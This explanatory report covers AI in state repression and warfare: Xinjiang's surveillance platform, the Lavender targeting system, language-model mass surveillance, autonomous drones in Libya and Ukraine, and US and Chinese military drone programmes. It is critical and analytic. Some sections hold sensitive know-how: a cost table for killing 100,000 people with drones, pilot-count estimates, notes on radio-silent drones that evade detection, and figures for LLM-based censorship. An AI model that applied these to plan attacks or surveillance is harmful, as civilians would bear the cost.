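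Human Rights Watch also noted that most of the app's criteria didn't mention ethnicity or religion, and that the platform collected data on everyone in Xinjiang. Yet it is confident that everyone on the Aksu list is Uyghur, although Uyghurs make up only 80% of residents in the area the list seems to come from. If the criteria and the officials had been neutral, roughly 400 of the 2,000 names should have belonged to other groups. Either the criteria that mattered most were ones that mainly Uyghurs met, such as studying the Quran, or officials let people from other groups go, but the list doesn't show which.

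An official who had worked with the platform gave Human Rights Watch an account that suggests the software was less important than it seems. He said that he and his colleagues at first arrested people for spreading terrorist videos or sending money to a banned group. Later every area had an arrest quota, so they picked up drunkards, lazy people and people who had argued with their neighbours, and accused them of extremism. The camps could not hold all the detainees, so the government built more camps.

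The same official said the checks then became less thorough. The platform sent out far more alerts than anyone could investigate properly. If it had lost track of a villager, officials would go to his house, ask whether he had been working in his fields, and enter "yes" in the app. The official said that everyone wanted to leave and nobody was doing the work properly. The government had foreseen some of this. The app also scored officials on how well they completed their tasks, and those who failed could be detained themselves.

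### Did the software make the detentions possible?

Under Mao Zedong the state tied people to the place where they were registered and could detain anyone who left it. After 1979 China's economy needed workers who could move around, and most of those controls became obsolete. Human Rights Watch argues that Xinjiang's combination of checkpoints and databases let the authorities bring back a Mao-era degree of control but vary it by person, so that they could imprison one, confine another to a town and let a third travel to work. Doing this for 13 million people with paper files would be very hard.

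The argument is weaker for the camps themselves. Governments interned huge numbers of people long before computers, and the official's account shows that a quota can be filled without any scoring. The campaign also relied heavily on human labour. From 2014 the authorities sent 200,000 officials from government agencies and state companies to visit and watch people at home. This evidence suggests that the leadership decided on mass detention, and that the software sped up the detentions and extended them to people the local police would never have noticed.

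The software may have mattered mostly because it made people afraid. Samantha Hoffman, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, told ICIJ that the apparent randomness was part of the design, since people never know when they are in trouble. That uncertainty helps explain the behaviour of former residents, who told Human Rights Watch that they avoided saying anything of substance to relatives or neighbours, or on social media. But randomness can also weaken the threat, which works best on people who believe that obedience will protect them. If obedient people are as likely to disappear as disobedient ones, obedience no longer protects anybody.

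Officials also used the platform's data to vet applicants for police jobs and poverty relief, and to choose politically reliable people for a scheme that sent Uyghurs to distant factories. In January 2020 CETC had a contract worth nearly $43 million for an IJOP in Ningxia, another region with a large Muslim minority, though it is unclear how the authorities there use it.

### Face recognition and protest in the rest of China

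Researchers can't isolate what AI adds to repression in Xinjiang, because so much else happened there at once. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) instead compared hundreds of prefectures, the level of government below the province, across the rest of China. It took 9,267 protests, public demands and political threats between 2014 and 2020 from a database built on news reports, and matched them to nearly three million government purchase contracts. Police and other security agencies had signed 28,023 of those contracts with face-recognition companies.

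They first found that unrest leads the police to buy the technology. When unrest in a prefecture was one standard deviation higher (a measure of how much a quantity usually varies), its security agencies bought about 0.2 standard deviations more face-recognition AI in the next quarter. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest, which suggests that the police were reacting to it.

Something else, such as a local boom that angers people and brings in money for police equipment, might still cause both the unrest and the purchases. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, because thunder or heavy rain can change whether people protest on a given day but shouldn't otherwise affect what the police buy three months later. An algorithm selected the most useful predictors of unrest from 18 weather measurements, combined with whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. The unrest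 predicted this way led to a larger increase in purchases, of between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

The harder question is whether the purchases worked. A simple comparison would mislead, because the places that buy most are the ones with most unrest, and the technology would seem to cause protest. Beraja and colleagues looked instead at how much unrest followed when the weather favoured it, and whether this depended on how much AI the police already had. Leaving out the adjustments for place, quarter and local conditions, their model is:

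unrest = a × (AI already bought) + b × (favourable weather) + c × (favourable weather × AI already bought)

If the technology suppresses protest, *c* should be negative. In the basic version, with all variables measured in standard deviations, *b* is 0.92 and *c* is −0.23. Favourable weather therefore raised unrest by 0.92 in a prefecture with an average stock of AI, but by 0.69 in one whose stock was a standard deviation higher. In places that had also bought many high-resolution cameras, the effect of weather fell by more than half. Cameras without the software made no detectable difference.

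Beraja and colleagues tested other explanations. Face recognition purchases by hospitals, schools and state banks did not predict calm, as they should have if well-run prefectures simply had both more technology and less protest. Neither past unrest nor police hiring explained the result.

The study is careful, but its central estimate is somewhat weak. In two of its four versions, the effect of AI on unrest meets only the loosest of the usual statistical thresholds, at which chance alone would produce such a result up to one time in ten. The study could draw on random variation in the weather, but not in who bought AI. It also counted contracts without observing how the police used the equipment, so the fall in protest could come from arrests, fear of arrest or something else the police changed at the same time. Censorship might distort the counts of unrest, although similar results for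 protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity, make this less likely.

The study also provides little information about Xinjiang because its main analysis leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments, which make up almost 40% of the security contracts there.

The study also cannot show that AI keeps the Chinese government in power. Beraja and colleagues say explicitly that they don't think China's stability rests mainly on AI. They measured a reduction in local incidents, mostly small ones, and a government can survive many of those. The data contain no national uprising, so they can't show whether the same tools would hold one back.

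They also found that a year after buying the technology, police departments were hiring fewer people, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. In Xinjiang, however, the software had created work for hundreds of thousands of officials. The difference is probably in the task, since a camera can replace an officer who watches a street but can't visit a family or guard a camp.

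The other finding is that within two years of a first security contract from a place with recent unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, many of them for commercial customers. The firm was also about three times as likely to start exporting. Spending on repression therefore helped to pay for better technology, which other governments could then buy.

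### Lavender and the bombing of Gaza

Abraham (2024) reported in the magazine *+972* that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to list people to kill in Gaza, marking tens of thousands as suspected militants. According to Fortune (2024), which summarised the investigation, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 based on how many characteristics they shared with known militants. People with high scores became potential targets, as many as 37,000 at one point.

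The Conversation describes two related systems that were reportedly used: Habsora, which proposed buildings and facilities to bomb, and Where's Daddy?, which tracked people on Lavender's list and alerted the army when they came home, often to their families. A former intelligence officer called Habsora "a mass assassination factory". All three are decision-support systems for targeting, because by every account a person authorised the bombing.

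The sources said the army knew Lavender to be about 90% accurate. This must mean that roughly one name in ten on its list was wrong, or about 3,700 of the 37,000 names it is said to have held. If the system had been wrong about one in ten of all the people it scored, it would have listed some 200,000 of Gaza's more than two million inhabitants by mistake, far more than the total number of names on the list.

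The true error rate may be even higher than that. Fortune reports that the data behind Lavender included some civil defence workers. If the army counted them as militants when it trained the system, it may also have counted them as correct identifications when it checked the results. The error rate also covers only the people on the list, and leaves out relatives and neighbours who were in the building when the bomb fell, even if the target was correctly identified.

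Abraham's sources were most critical of the human review. One described staff as a "rubber stamp" who spent about 20 seconds on each target, just enough to make sure that it was a man (reprinted in Longreads, 2024). Early in the war, the army did not require them to examine the underlying intelligence. This check catches a woman whom the software has marked by mistake, but not an innocent man. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

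The Israeli military disputed this. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), it confirmed that its intelligence officers use AI but said the output is only advisory and people make the key decisions. Nover adds in *Israel's lethal AI* that the military did not deny Lavender's existence. Both sides therefore agree that AI is used in targeting, but the size of the list, the error rate and the 20-second figure come from intelligence officers whom the magazine did not name, and Fortune said it could not verify their claims.

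The two accounts may both be true, because a system can be advisory under the army's rules even if the officers almost always agree with it. The army could largely settle the matter by publishing how often its officers rejected a name and how long they took. If about one name in ten was wrong and the officers rejected almost none, their review missed most of the errors.

Killing on this scale did not necessarily require AI, since 37,000 people is a manageable number for a large intelligence service. If each name took an analyst a full day, about 150 analysts could get through the list in a year. But the army could not have produced such a list by hand within weeks and kept it up to date. According to Fortune's summary, most of the people on the list were of low importance, and the sources gave this, along with the list's length, as the reason they checked each name for only seconds. The software's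 speed seems to have made it worthwhile to hunt individually for people whom no analyst would previously have had time to study. The army decided separately how many bystanders a strike was allowed to kill, and Abraham describes its policy on that as permissive.

### What changes when software can read

The Xinjiang platform was much better at counting calls than at analyzing what was said in them. It could register the woman's four calls from abroad, but officials had to question her to learn what they were about. Officials also searched phones for forbidden apps and files, and wrote up their suspicions in text boxes that other officials had to read. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can read those entries in their place.

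AI mostly saves time in drawing up detention lists, but it could also let a government read everything that a population writes, which would otherwise take more workers than any government could spare. As a rough calculation, suppose that each of Xinjiang's 13 million Turkic Muslims sends 40 messages a day and that a person needs ten seconds to read and judge one. Reading them all would take about 180,000 people working eight hours a day, almost as many as the government sent out on home visits. If the average message has 15 words and a small language model costs 20 cents per million words, the model could read them all for about $1,600 a day. Prices and messaging habits vary a lot, but the model would still cost far less than the workers even if the estimate were off by a factor of ten or a hundred.

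The base-rate problem is larger here. If the model wrongly flagged one harmless message in a thousand, it would produce about 520,000 false alarms a day, and officials in Xinjiang could not keep up with the far cruder alerts they already had. False alarms are a serious obstacle for a government that wants to arrest the right people, but much less of one for a censor, who can block every flagged message. Wrongly deleting a message does the censor almost no harm, and most senders will never find out why it failed to arrive. Bulk censorship is therefore likely to be an easier use of language models than bulk detention.

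A government could also use the models to monitor its own officials. In Xinjiang, tired officials protected some villagers, perhaps unintentionally, by reporting that everything was fine. Software that compared each report with the villager's phone location and the wording of the previous month's report would expose many of these reports.

A model can read only what the state can intercept, and encrypted messages are hard to intercept in bulk. This may help explain why the Xinjiang authorities treated the use of WhatsApp and similar tools as grounds for suspicion, since doing so pushes people towards services that the state can monitor. People also still have to make the arrests. The public evidence that any government uses models to read a whole population's messages is far thinner than the evidence from Xinjiang, so the argument rests mainly on the tasks for which the authorities there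 had too few people. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, goes further and forecasts that much more capable AI could make surveillance total.

Democracies already have many of the parts of such a system. China's police took their model of "intelligence-led policing", which bases every decision on data, from British forces, which developed it in the 1990s. The American company Thermo Fisher sold DNA sequencers to the police in Xinjiang until 2019. Human Rights Watch thinks surveillance can erode democratic institutions too, but that privacy laws, independent courts and a free press help expose and check abuses. In Xinjiang, police and other officials decided on detentions by themselves, and detainees had no lawyer or trial. Democratic safeguards work mostly after the state has collected the data, when somebody tries to use it against a person. A government that later weakened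 the courts would already have linked records on everyone in the country, and would only have to choose a new threshold for flagging people.

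## Autonomous drones in war, from Libya to Ukraine, 2020 to 2026

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known early report of autonomous drones hunting people comes from Libya's civil war. In March 2020 the UN-backed Government of National Accord launched an offensive around Tripoli and drove back Khalifa Haftar's forces. A year later a UN panel of experts wrote that either unmanned combat aircraft or lethal autonomous weapons had hunted down Haftar's retreating troops and supply convoys. The panel named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints the panel's account and some of the argument that followed.

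According to the panel, the weapons' programming let them attack without a data link to an operator, a capability it called "fire, forget and find". The panel did not establish that any Kargu-2 attacked without its link, or that one killed anybody that way. The journalist James Vincent, whose article Rešlová includes, took the panel to mean that Haftar's troops "suffered significant casualties" from the drones, but in the panel's paragraph the phrase seems to refer to the troops' air-defence systems.

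Experts disagreed about what the passage showed. Kallenborn thought it "heavily implies" that the drones used AI to pick targets. Jack McDonald, who lectures on war at King's College London, accepted that a Kargu-2 could work autonomously but said that nobody necessarily knew whether it had. He added that howitzers and long-range missiles were used in the same fighting, so it was hard to say which weapon had killed whom. The manufacturer, STM, advertises software that can engage a vehicle or a person, but it has a commercial interest in making its drones sound capable.

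To prove a case like this, an outside investigator would have to show that the drone was in autonomous mode, that its software picked the victim, and that the drone's explosion caused the death. Wreckage and bodies may establish the third point, but seldom the first two. As Kallenborn put it, "The Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually."

Even if the attack were proven, it would not have been the first by an autonomous weapon. In the 1980s Israel developed the Harpy, a loitering munition that can wait up to nine hours for a radar to switch on. Radars are easier to distinguish from civilians than soldiers are. Kallenborn notes that a child walking down the street will not be carrying a powerful radar, but software that looks for soldiers in a camera image might mistake the child for a soldier.

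In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), the lawyer Hitoshi Nasu considers the hunt for a first victim misguided and asks instead whether the drones could be used in compliance with the law of war. That question is pressing because the panel described men in retreat. A drone might detect that a man has thrown down his rifle, but not that he is too badly hurt to let go of it. Nasu argues that a commander who knows this and launches anyway may in effect be ordering that nobody survive, which the law forbids. He also thinks commanders can avoid most of the danger to civilians by using such drones only where no civilians are present.

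### Why jamming pushes armies towards autonomy

The pilot of an ordinary attack drone steers it and watches its video by radio. An enemy can break both links by transmitting noise on the same frequencies, and the signal is often weakest when the drone is low and close to its target. The enemy can also listen for the signals and learn that a drone is coming.

Armies have responded by automating the pilot's tasks one at a time. Navigation is the easiest to automate. According to the International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*, Ukrainian intelligence thinks Russia gave its V2U attack drone camera navigation because Ukraine was jamming satellite signals so effectively. The drone compares its camera images with stored pictures of the terrain.

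The next step is terminal guidance, which lets the drone hit a target the pilot has already marked even if the link then fails. The remaining step is to let the software search an area and choose a target itself, so the drone needs no link after launch.

A drone that flies without a radio link gives electronic defences no signal to detect or jam. Mediafax's *Dezvăluire. Rușii folosesc drone complet autonome, invizibile pentru detectoare și interferențele electromagnetice* relays an account by an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry of a captured Russian drone that had a camera and a computer but no control antenna, video link or radio emissions. Most of Ukraine's detectors look for control signals, so they would miss it.

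Radio silence also means that nobody can call the drone back if a bus pulls up beside the target, or see what it hit. Never transmitting is the best protection against jamming, but it prevents drones from coordinating by radio, which is the usual way of forming a swarm. Jamming therefore gives militaries more reason to build independent drones that each look for their own target than to build the coordinated swarms that earlier writers described.

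Drones can resist jamming without being autonomous. Both armies in Ukraine also fly drones that a pilot controls through a long trailing fibre-optic cable, which radio jammers cannot block. However, the cable limits range and can snag or break, and each drone still needs a pilot.

Maas and colleagues cite early US military studies that found autonomy adds tactical value only under particular battlefield conditions. Heavy jamming is one such condition, and it is present along much of the front in Ukraine.

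### What armies in Ukraine use every day

Terminal guidance is well documented and common. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarizes a *New York Times* investigation, reports that terminal guidance was the only form of machine vision for targeting that either side had used at scale by the summer of 2026.

24 Kanal's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів* quotes Major Danylo Polozhukhno of Ukraine's 21st unmanned systems regiment, who describes the same practice. He said that his unit's drones can lock on to a target, track it and steer themselves over the last metres, but that the unit does not use drones that select and strike targets without an operator. His government forbids such drones, so he would be unlikely to say anything else in public, but his account fits the rest of the evidence.

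Ukraine's rules reserve the final decision to strike for a person, but Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, told *The New York Times* that the country had tested a fully autonomous system in Russian-occupied Crimea. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that the system's targets were fuel stores and military equipment. Meduza knew of no deaths from these tests. Fedorov's statement is stronger evidence than a rumour from the front because he was the minister responsible, but it gives outsiders little information about how well the system worked.

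Nobody seems to have a reliable count of the autonomous drones in use. Reports suggest they make up a small share of the millions of drones in the Russia-Ukraine war (McAuliffe 2026, *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*). Africanews reports that campaigners for a ban, who have no obvious reason to play the problem down, also say armed forces have used drones that strike independently in select instances but have not rolled them out widely.

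### The "Terminator" test of 2024

In June 2026 a Ukrainian drone maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, said that ten autonomous quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers about two years earlier. He was speaking to *New Scientist* at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*.

HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο* gives more of Kokhanovskyy's account. A Ukrainian unit near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar programmed the quadcopters to fly three to five kilometres towards the front, which took about ten minutes. They then switched to a "Terminator mode", in which an AI model looked for targets and attacked them. The unit had no video from the drones and no way to stop them. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," Kokhanovskyy said. The unit later sent piloted drones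 to check the area and found what he described as a couple of soldiers and one truck.

If he is right, this was an autonomous weapon by any of the usual definitions, because people chose only the place and the time. But there is no footage of the attacks. The unit inferred from what it found afterwards that the drones had killed the soldiers, and many other weapons were also killing people in the area. Kokhanovskyy supplied the technology but did not oversee the test. He also has an interest in the subject, since he is developing drones to intercept Russian ones and wants the government to drop its requirement that a person confirm each attack. On the other hand, he said the test was never repeated on a wider scale, which someone exaggerating to promote the technology would be unlikely to say.

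Gerald Mako writes in *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that Ukraine has not confirmed the test and is unlikely to. He calls the ten drones a small swarm, but nothing in Kokhanovskyy's account suggests that they communicated with one another, so they are better described as ten separate autonomous weapons.

Mako also warns that attacks like this may leave no operator logs or video. Investigators would then struggle to establish whether an attack was lawful, and the side responsible could more easily deny it. After the Chasiv Yar test, for example, even the people who launched the drones had to go and look at the results.

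### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The strongest evidence of deaths from autonomous drones comes from Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station and killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men. Ukrainian officials and experts told *The New York Times* that software had selected the drone's final target. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) quotes Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, who called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

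Operators had sent the drone to that particular petrol station. Investigators think that as it approached, it began to search for propane tanks, which its developers had trained it to recognise. But it failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below.

The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted a radio signal. The drones had cameras but no antennas for an operator to use. In the wreckage, investigators found a small commercial computer made by the American chip company Nvidia, which confirmed the model from reporters' photographs. The computer's memory was not encrypted, so the Ukrainians could examine stored terrain pictures and code that they said listed the kinds of object the drone would attack.

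Most of this evidence would also fit a drone that flies to a fixed point and explodes there. Such a drone needs no antenna and can navigate with a camera and a computer, but it is no more autonomous in its targeting than an old cruise missile. Only the code distinguishes a drone that picks its own target from one that doesn't, and the public knows about the code only from officials of a country at war with Russia. The reporters photographed wreckage from other drones, and Meduza notes that the one that killed the three people does not appear in the article. According to Antena 3's *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*, Bondar calls the Nvidia computer the best evidence that Russia is experimenting with autonomous AI, which is a weaker claim than that such weapons are in general use.

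Still, this case is much better supported than the one in Libya. An autonomous drone leaves no operator's log, but it has to carry its instructions on board, and anyone who recovers its computer intact may be able to read them. Russia could prevent this by encrypting the memory, so future cases may be harder to prove.

The attack is also close to the line between terminal guidance and an autonomous weapon, and McAuliffe calls it a less complete form of autonomy. A person chose the petrol station, and the software was supposed to choose a tank within it. The tanks at one petrol station might qualify as a specific group of targets under the American directive, which would make the drone semi-autonomous. But if the drone would have attacked any similar tank that came into view, perhaps one behind a house in the next street, it was selecting its own target. Someone who can read the drone's code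 could determine whether it would have done so.

The software probably made little difference to the outcome for the three people who died. It apparently did not mistake them for a target, and the fatal error was in steering, which human pilots also get wrong. People put them in danger by deciding to send an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city.

Other reports claim more. *UN to debate rules for 'killer robots'*, an AFP report in The Times of Israel, says that Russia has "reportedly" used fully autonomous drones to deadly effect, and Mediafax describes wide use of the new Molniya around Zaporizhzhia. Russia's trials of self-targeting drones began before this attack. Its forces had used the V2U in combat since February 2025 and, according to Tom's Hardware, tested it for months before turning to the Molniya in May 2026. Russia appears to be testing these drones in real attacks on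 a city, and one of the tests appears to have killed three people. It is not known how many others Russia has launched, or whether any of them was searching for people rather than objects.

### The earlier cost estimates after six years of war

The sceptics were most clearly wrong to assume that production would be limited. The war in Ukraine has involved millions of drones, and the factories that make them exist because armies wanted drones for ordinary fighting, without anyone needing to plan for mass killing.

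Some of the other barriers they described have also turned out lower than expected. Maas and colleagues thought that the growing computing needs of the most advanced AI, and a shortage of experts, might slow the spread of many military systems. That may be true of the most advanced AI, but a drone does not need it to recognise a propane tank. The Nvidia computers in the Russian drones are consumer products, with versions from $249, and American export controls cover data-centre chips but not these, according to Tom's Hardware. Russia gets them even though Nvidia does not sell there. The company says it cannot track its products after sale, and Ukrainian officials say about 60% of the foreign parts in Russian weapons arrive through China. Maas and colleagues also cited a forecast by the political scientist Michael Horowitz that most military AI would go into areas such as logistics and training.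 Those areas may still have more uses, but large numbers of drones with terminal guidance now use AI at the front line.

The people who warned about swarms have so far been wrong about price. Aguirre put a small lethal drone at $100 in his cost formula, and Turchin imagined one at about $1. The onboard computer alone now costs more than twice Aguirre's figure, not counting the aircraft, battery, camera and explosive. A simpler chip might work, and large orders would lower the price, but a self-targeting drone for $100 does not seem to exist yet.

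Kokhanovskyy's test gives a rough estimate of the success rate. If ten drones killed two soldiers, that is 0.2 deaths per drone, compared with the 0.5 that Aguirre assumed. The estimate is too uncertain to rely on much. Even if every detail is true and the drones succeeded or failed independently, two successes in ten are statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. That range includes both Aguirre's optimistic 50% and a pessimistic 5%.

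The table applies the formula to 100,000 deaths, using Aguirre's assumption that delivery doubles the price. The $500 price is a guess at the cost of a complete drone.

| Assumptions | Unit price | Deaths per drone | Drones needed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's | $100 | 0.5 | 200,000 | $40 million |
| Onboard computer only | $249 | 0.5 | 200,000 | $100 million |
| Onboard computer only, rate from the 2024 test | $249 | 0.2 | 500,000 | $249 million |
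| Complete drone, rate from the 2024 test | $500 | 0.2 | 500,000 | $500 million |
| Complete drone, pessimistic rate | $500 | 0.05 | 2 million | $2 billion |

In the fourth row, each death costs $5,000, about 60 times as much as with the nuclear missile in Maas and colleagues' comparison. They were therefore right that drones are an expensive way to kill a city's population, and the margin is wider than they thought. But their argument about limited production no longer holds, because this war has used far more than the half a million drones that were implausible for an army in 2020.

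Nearly all of the drones in the war in Ukraine still need an operator to choose the target. How long that remains true depends on what an army must change to make them autonomous. A drone with no computer needs new hardware. One with terminal guidance already has a camera and software that can follow an object, so letting it choose the object might mostly require new code. Mako points out that armies can update such software and spread it across their units far faster than they can write rules for it. Counting only autonomous drones may therefore greatly understate how close an army with a million terminal-guidance drones is to having a million autonomous weapons. But the new code would have to find targets in cluttered scenes, which is considerably harder than following a target that a pilot has marked.

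Supply could still limit a very large attack. Russia can evidently get enough of these computers for its tests through resellers, but buying half a million that way would be difficult, or at least difficult to hide. A country that makes its own chips would not have this problem. The adviser whom Mediafax cites identified a different computer in the drone he described, so Nvidia is probably not the only possible supplier.

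Delivery remains as hard as the sceptics said. The quadcopters near Chasiv Yar flew at most five kilometres, from positions an army already held. The Molniya, a small aeroplane, can fly further, but Russia also launches its attacks on Zaporizhzhia from territory its army controls. Neither case is evidence that somebody could ship hundreds of thousands of drones to a distant country and release them unnoticed.

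### How much autonomy adds to the number of possible victims

A simple calculation suggests that the scalability Russell warned about requires autonomy only when the attacker wants to kill quickly. If a flight takes ten minutes, one pilot could fly ten drones a day in under two hours. At that rate, about 137 pilots could fly the 500,000 drones in the table in a year. With four helpers for each pilot, the force would number fewer than 700 people. Flying all the drones in a single day would take 50,000 pilots.

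Autonomy would thus matter greatly in a surprise attack, which has to be finished before people take shelter. A government with a few hundred willing pilots doesn't need autonomy for a campaign of killing that lasts months. A large state could probably find 137 pilots willing to take part, even though pilots can refuse and each of them sees the victim.

Warnings about autonomous weapons may have put too much weight on the machine's choice of target. People who were reassured because truly autonomous drones were rare may also have overlooked how much harm piloted drones can do.

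### Why success against soldiers is a poor guide to attacks on civilians

Armies measure a drone's success by whether it hits what its pilot aimed at, which may be a truck, a gun or an empty trench, so even a perfect hit rate would not show how many people each drone kills. Pilots at the front also have reconnaissance drones to find targets for them, and they save their own drones for valuable targets. A drone released over a city to find someone does not have this help.

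In another way, civilians are easier targets than soldiers, who carry jammers, hang nets, shoot at drones and know how to hide. Most civilians can do little of this.

Walls, by contrast, limit how many people drones can kill. Suppose that one person in ten in a city of a million is outdoors when an attack starts, and that the drones cannot get into buildings. However many drones there are, and however accurate, they can kill at most 100,000 people before the survivors go inside. Once there are enough drones to reach that limit, extra ones would mostly be wasted.

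A siege would drive more people outdoors every day to look for food and water, so a success rate from the battlefield could be too low for a long attack on a city. It could also be too high for a surprise attack. Nobody has good data on either kind of attack.

Drones can also harm a population while killing few of its members. According to Tom's Hardware, Zaporizhzhia has put up about 240 miles of anti-drone netting, along with plastic sheets around propane tanks to confuse the drones' image recognition. If people are too afraid to go to work, meet or queue for food, an attacker gains considerable power over a city with few drones.

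### Attacks on civilians so far

Antena 3, which retells the *New York Times* investigation, counts the three people at the petrol station among thousands of Ukrainian civilians killed in Russian air attacks, which include missiles and bombs as well as drones. Nobody has publicly documented any other civilian death in Ukraine from a Russian drone that selected its own target. So, as far as anyone has shown, people chose the targets in almost all of these attacks, either by steering the weapon or by programming its destination.

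There is less evidence from Sudan, where drones have also struck civilians during the civil war. Africanews lists the wars in Sudan, Ukraine and the Middle East among the conflicts that have caused alarm about autonomous weapons, but it identifies no strike in Sudan in which software chose the target. Without such a case, it is safer to assume that people chose the targets there too. A ban on autonomous weapons would probably not have stopped most of the attacks in either country.

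## Military AI programmes and defences against drones, 2023 to 2026

Outside the war in Ukraine, the American drone programmes are the easiest to follow, because Congress debates their budgets in public. China's swarm work is much harder to judge, since most of what outsiders know comes from state television.

### What the United States has ordered and delivered

In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap uncrewed aircraft, boats and other machines within two years. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defence, said it would help overcome China's advantage in ships, missiles and people. By the deadline the Pentagon had fielded only hundreds, according to a former official cited in the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2025). MeriTalk reported that thousands more were on contract. DroneXL (2026), a trade site, says the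 Pentagon moved Replicator to Special Operations Command after the programme struggled to meet its targets and the *Wall Street Journal* revealed a series of test failures.

Replicator's successor, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, received $226 million in fiscal 2026. The administration requested an often-quoted $54.6 billion for 2027, but $53.6 billion of that depends on a separate budget bill. Breaking Defense's *‘Truly concerns me’: DAWG director warns funding lapse could kill ‘momentum’* (2026) described the bill as increasingly unlikely to pass. Without it, the group would have about $1 billion. In October the Pentagon began folding the group into a new task force, and Congress had still not approved the defence budget, according to UA.News' *Pentagon incorporates DAWG into new autonomous warfare group*. Outsiders can't tell how much of the requested money would pay for autonomous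 weapons, because the group's director, General Steven Marks, says all its systems are classified.

The Drone Dominance Program has produced firmer orders. Soldiers test small attack drones in a series of contests, and the Pentagon buys from the winners. It ordered about 30,000 drones after the first contest and plans to buy about 60,000 after the second (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*). The goal is more than 200,000 by 2027. That is as many as Aguirre thought an attacker would need to kill 100,000 people, though these drones have a short range and mostly need pilots.

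The pilots' role may shrink. At the Senate Armed Services Committee hearing *To Receive Testimony on the American Small Drone Industrial Base* (2026), the programme's manager, Travis Metz, said the second contest would push companies towards drones that a pilot doesn't have to fly every moment, partly because of jamming. His colleague Owen West wanted to "plow in autonomy" by the second or third contest. When a senator asked about the risk of miscalculation, Metz answered that operators are "on the loop" 100% of the time. In military usage, that means they supervise a weapon and can stop it, so his assurance would be compatible with an operator-supervised autonomous weapon.

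The United States has also begun to use larger one-way attack drones, which fly to a target and explode. It first fired them in combat against Iran, days before that hearing in March 2026, and one senator said it had used hundreds. In November the Pentagon said it had delivered more than 1,300 such drones, over 100 uncrewed vessels and more than 24,000 counter-drone systems to Central Command, which covers the Middle East, for about $782 million. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Delivers Over 25,000 Drones, Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* gives the combined total, but about 94% of the items were for defence, so it is a poor measure of the growth of America's attack force.

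### Uncrewed combat aircraft and the control of swarms

At the expensive end, the US Air Force is buying Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that fly alongside piloted fighters. It awarded production contracts to General Atomics and Anduril in June 2026, and is separately buying the software that flies the jets, to make the software easier to update (D'Urso (2026), *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts*). In late September it had not yet chosen the software supplier, and one of the two models had not yet fired a live missile, according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force CCA programme to achieve multiple milestones*.

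The Air Force wants 500 of these jets by 2032, but what it has shown so far is more modest. ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* reports that in October an F-22 pilot gave broad instructions to one uncrewed jet, whose software worked out the manoeuvres and performed simulated combat tasks. The Air Force also wants 500 of a cheaper strike drone, which the Air Force secretary called "the autonomous bomber". That number depends on Congress, and prototypes are not due until 2028, according to The Vanguard USA's *Air Force targets MMA Reaper successor prototypes in 2028*.

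In January 2026 the Pentagon opened a contest, worth up to $100 million, for software that would let one operator command a mixed fleet of drones and boats from different manufacturers. A commander would state the desired effect, limits and timing in ordinary speech or text, and the software would turn these into tasks for each machine. ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* says the department will publish results after the contest ends. The Pentagon's statement of 19 November, relayed in Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), gives no figure for how many machines anyone has controlled this way.

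The planned Autonomous Warfare Command needs legislation and has a target date of October 2027, according to Vincent (2026) in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*. Replicator's record is a reason to treat such dates cautiously. Another is that the Pentagon still struggles to deliver technology quickly and within budget, as the government's auditors found in the GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026).

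### China's 200-drone demonstration

In January 2026 Chinese state television showed a test in which, the military said, a single soldier controlled more than 200 drones. Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026) attributes the test to the military's National University of Defence Technology. The drones could reportedly fly in formation and divide reconnaissance and strike tasks among themselves. According to Particle.news' *China Publicizes 200-Drone AI Swarm Controlled by One Soldier*, the developers also claimed that the drones could plan their own routes when jammed, but nobody has independently verified the claims.

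Even if every claim in the broadcast is true, giving orders to 200 drones is much easier than choosing 200 targets. If each drone found a different target and the soldier spent 20 seconds on each, as one intelligence officer who used Lavender said he did, approving them all would take about 67 minutes. In a fast attack, the soldier would have to approve targets in groups, choose them before launch, or let the drones choose. The broadcast doesn't show which of these the Chinese military intends.

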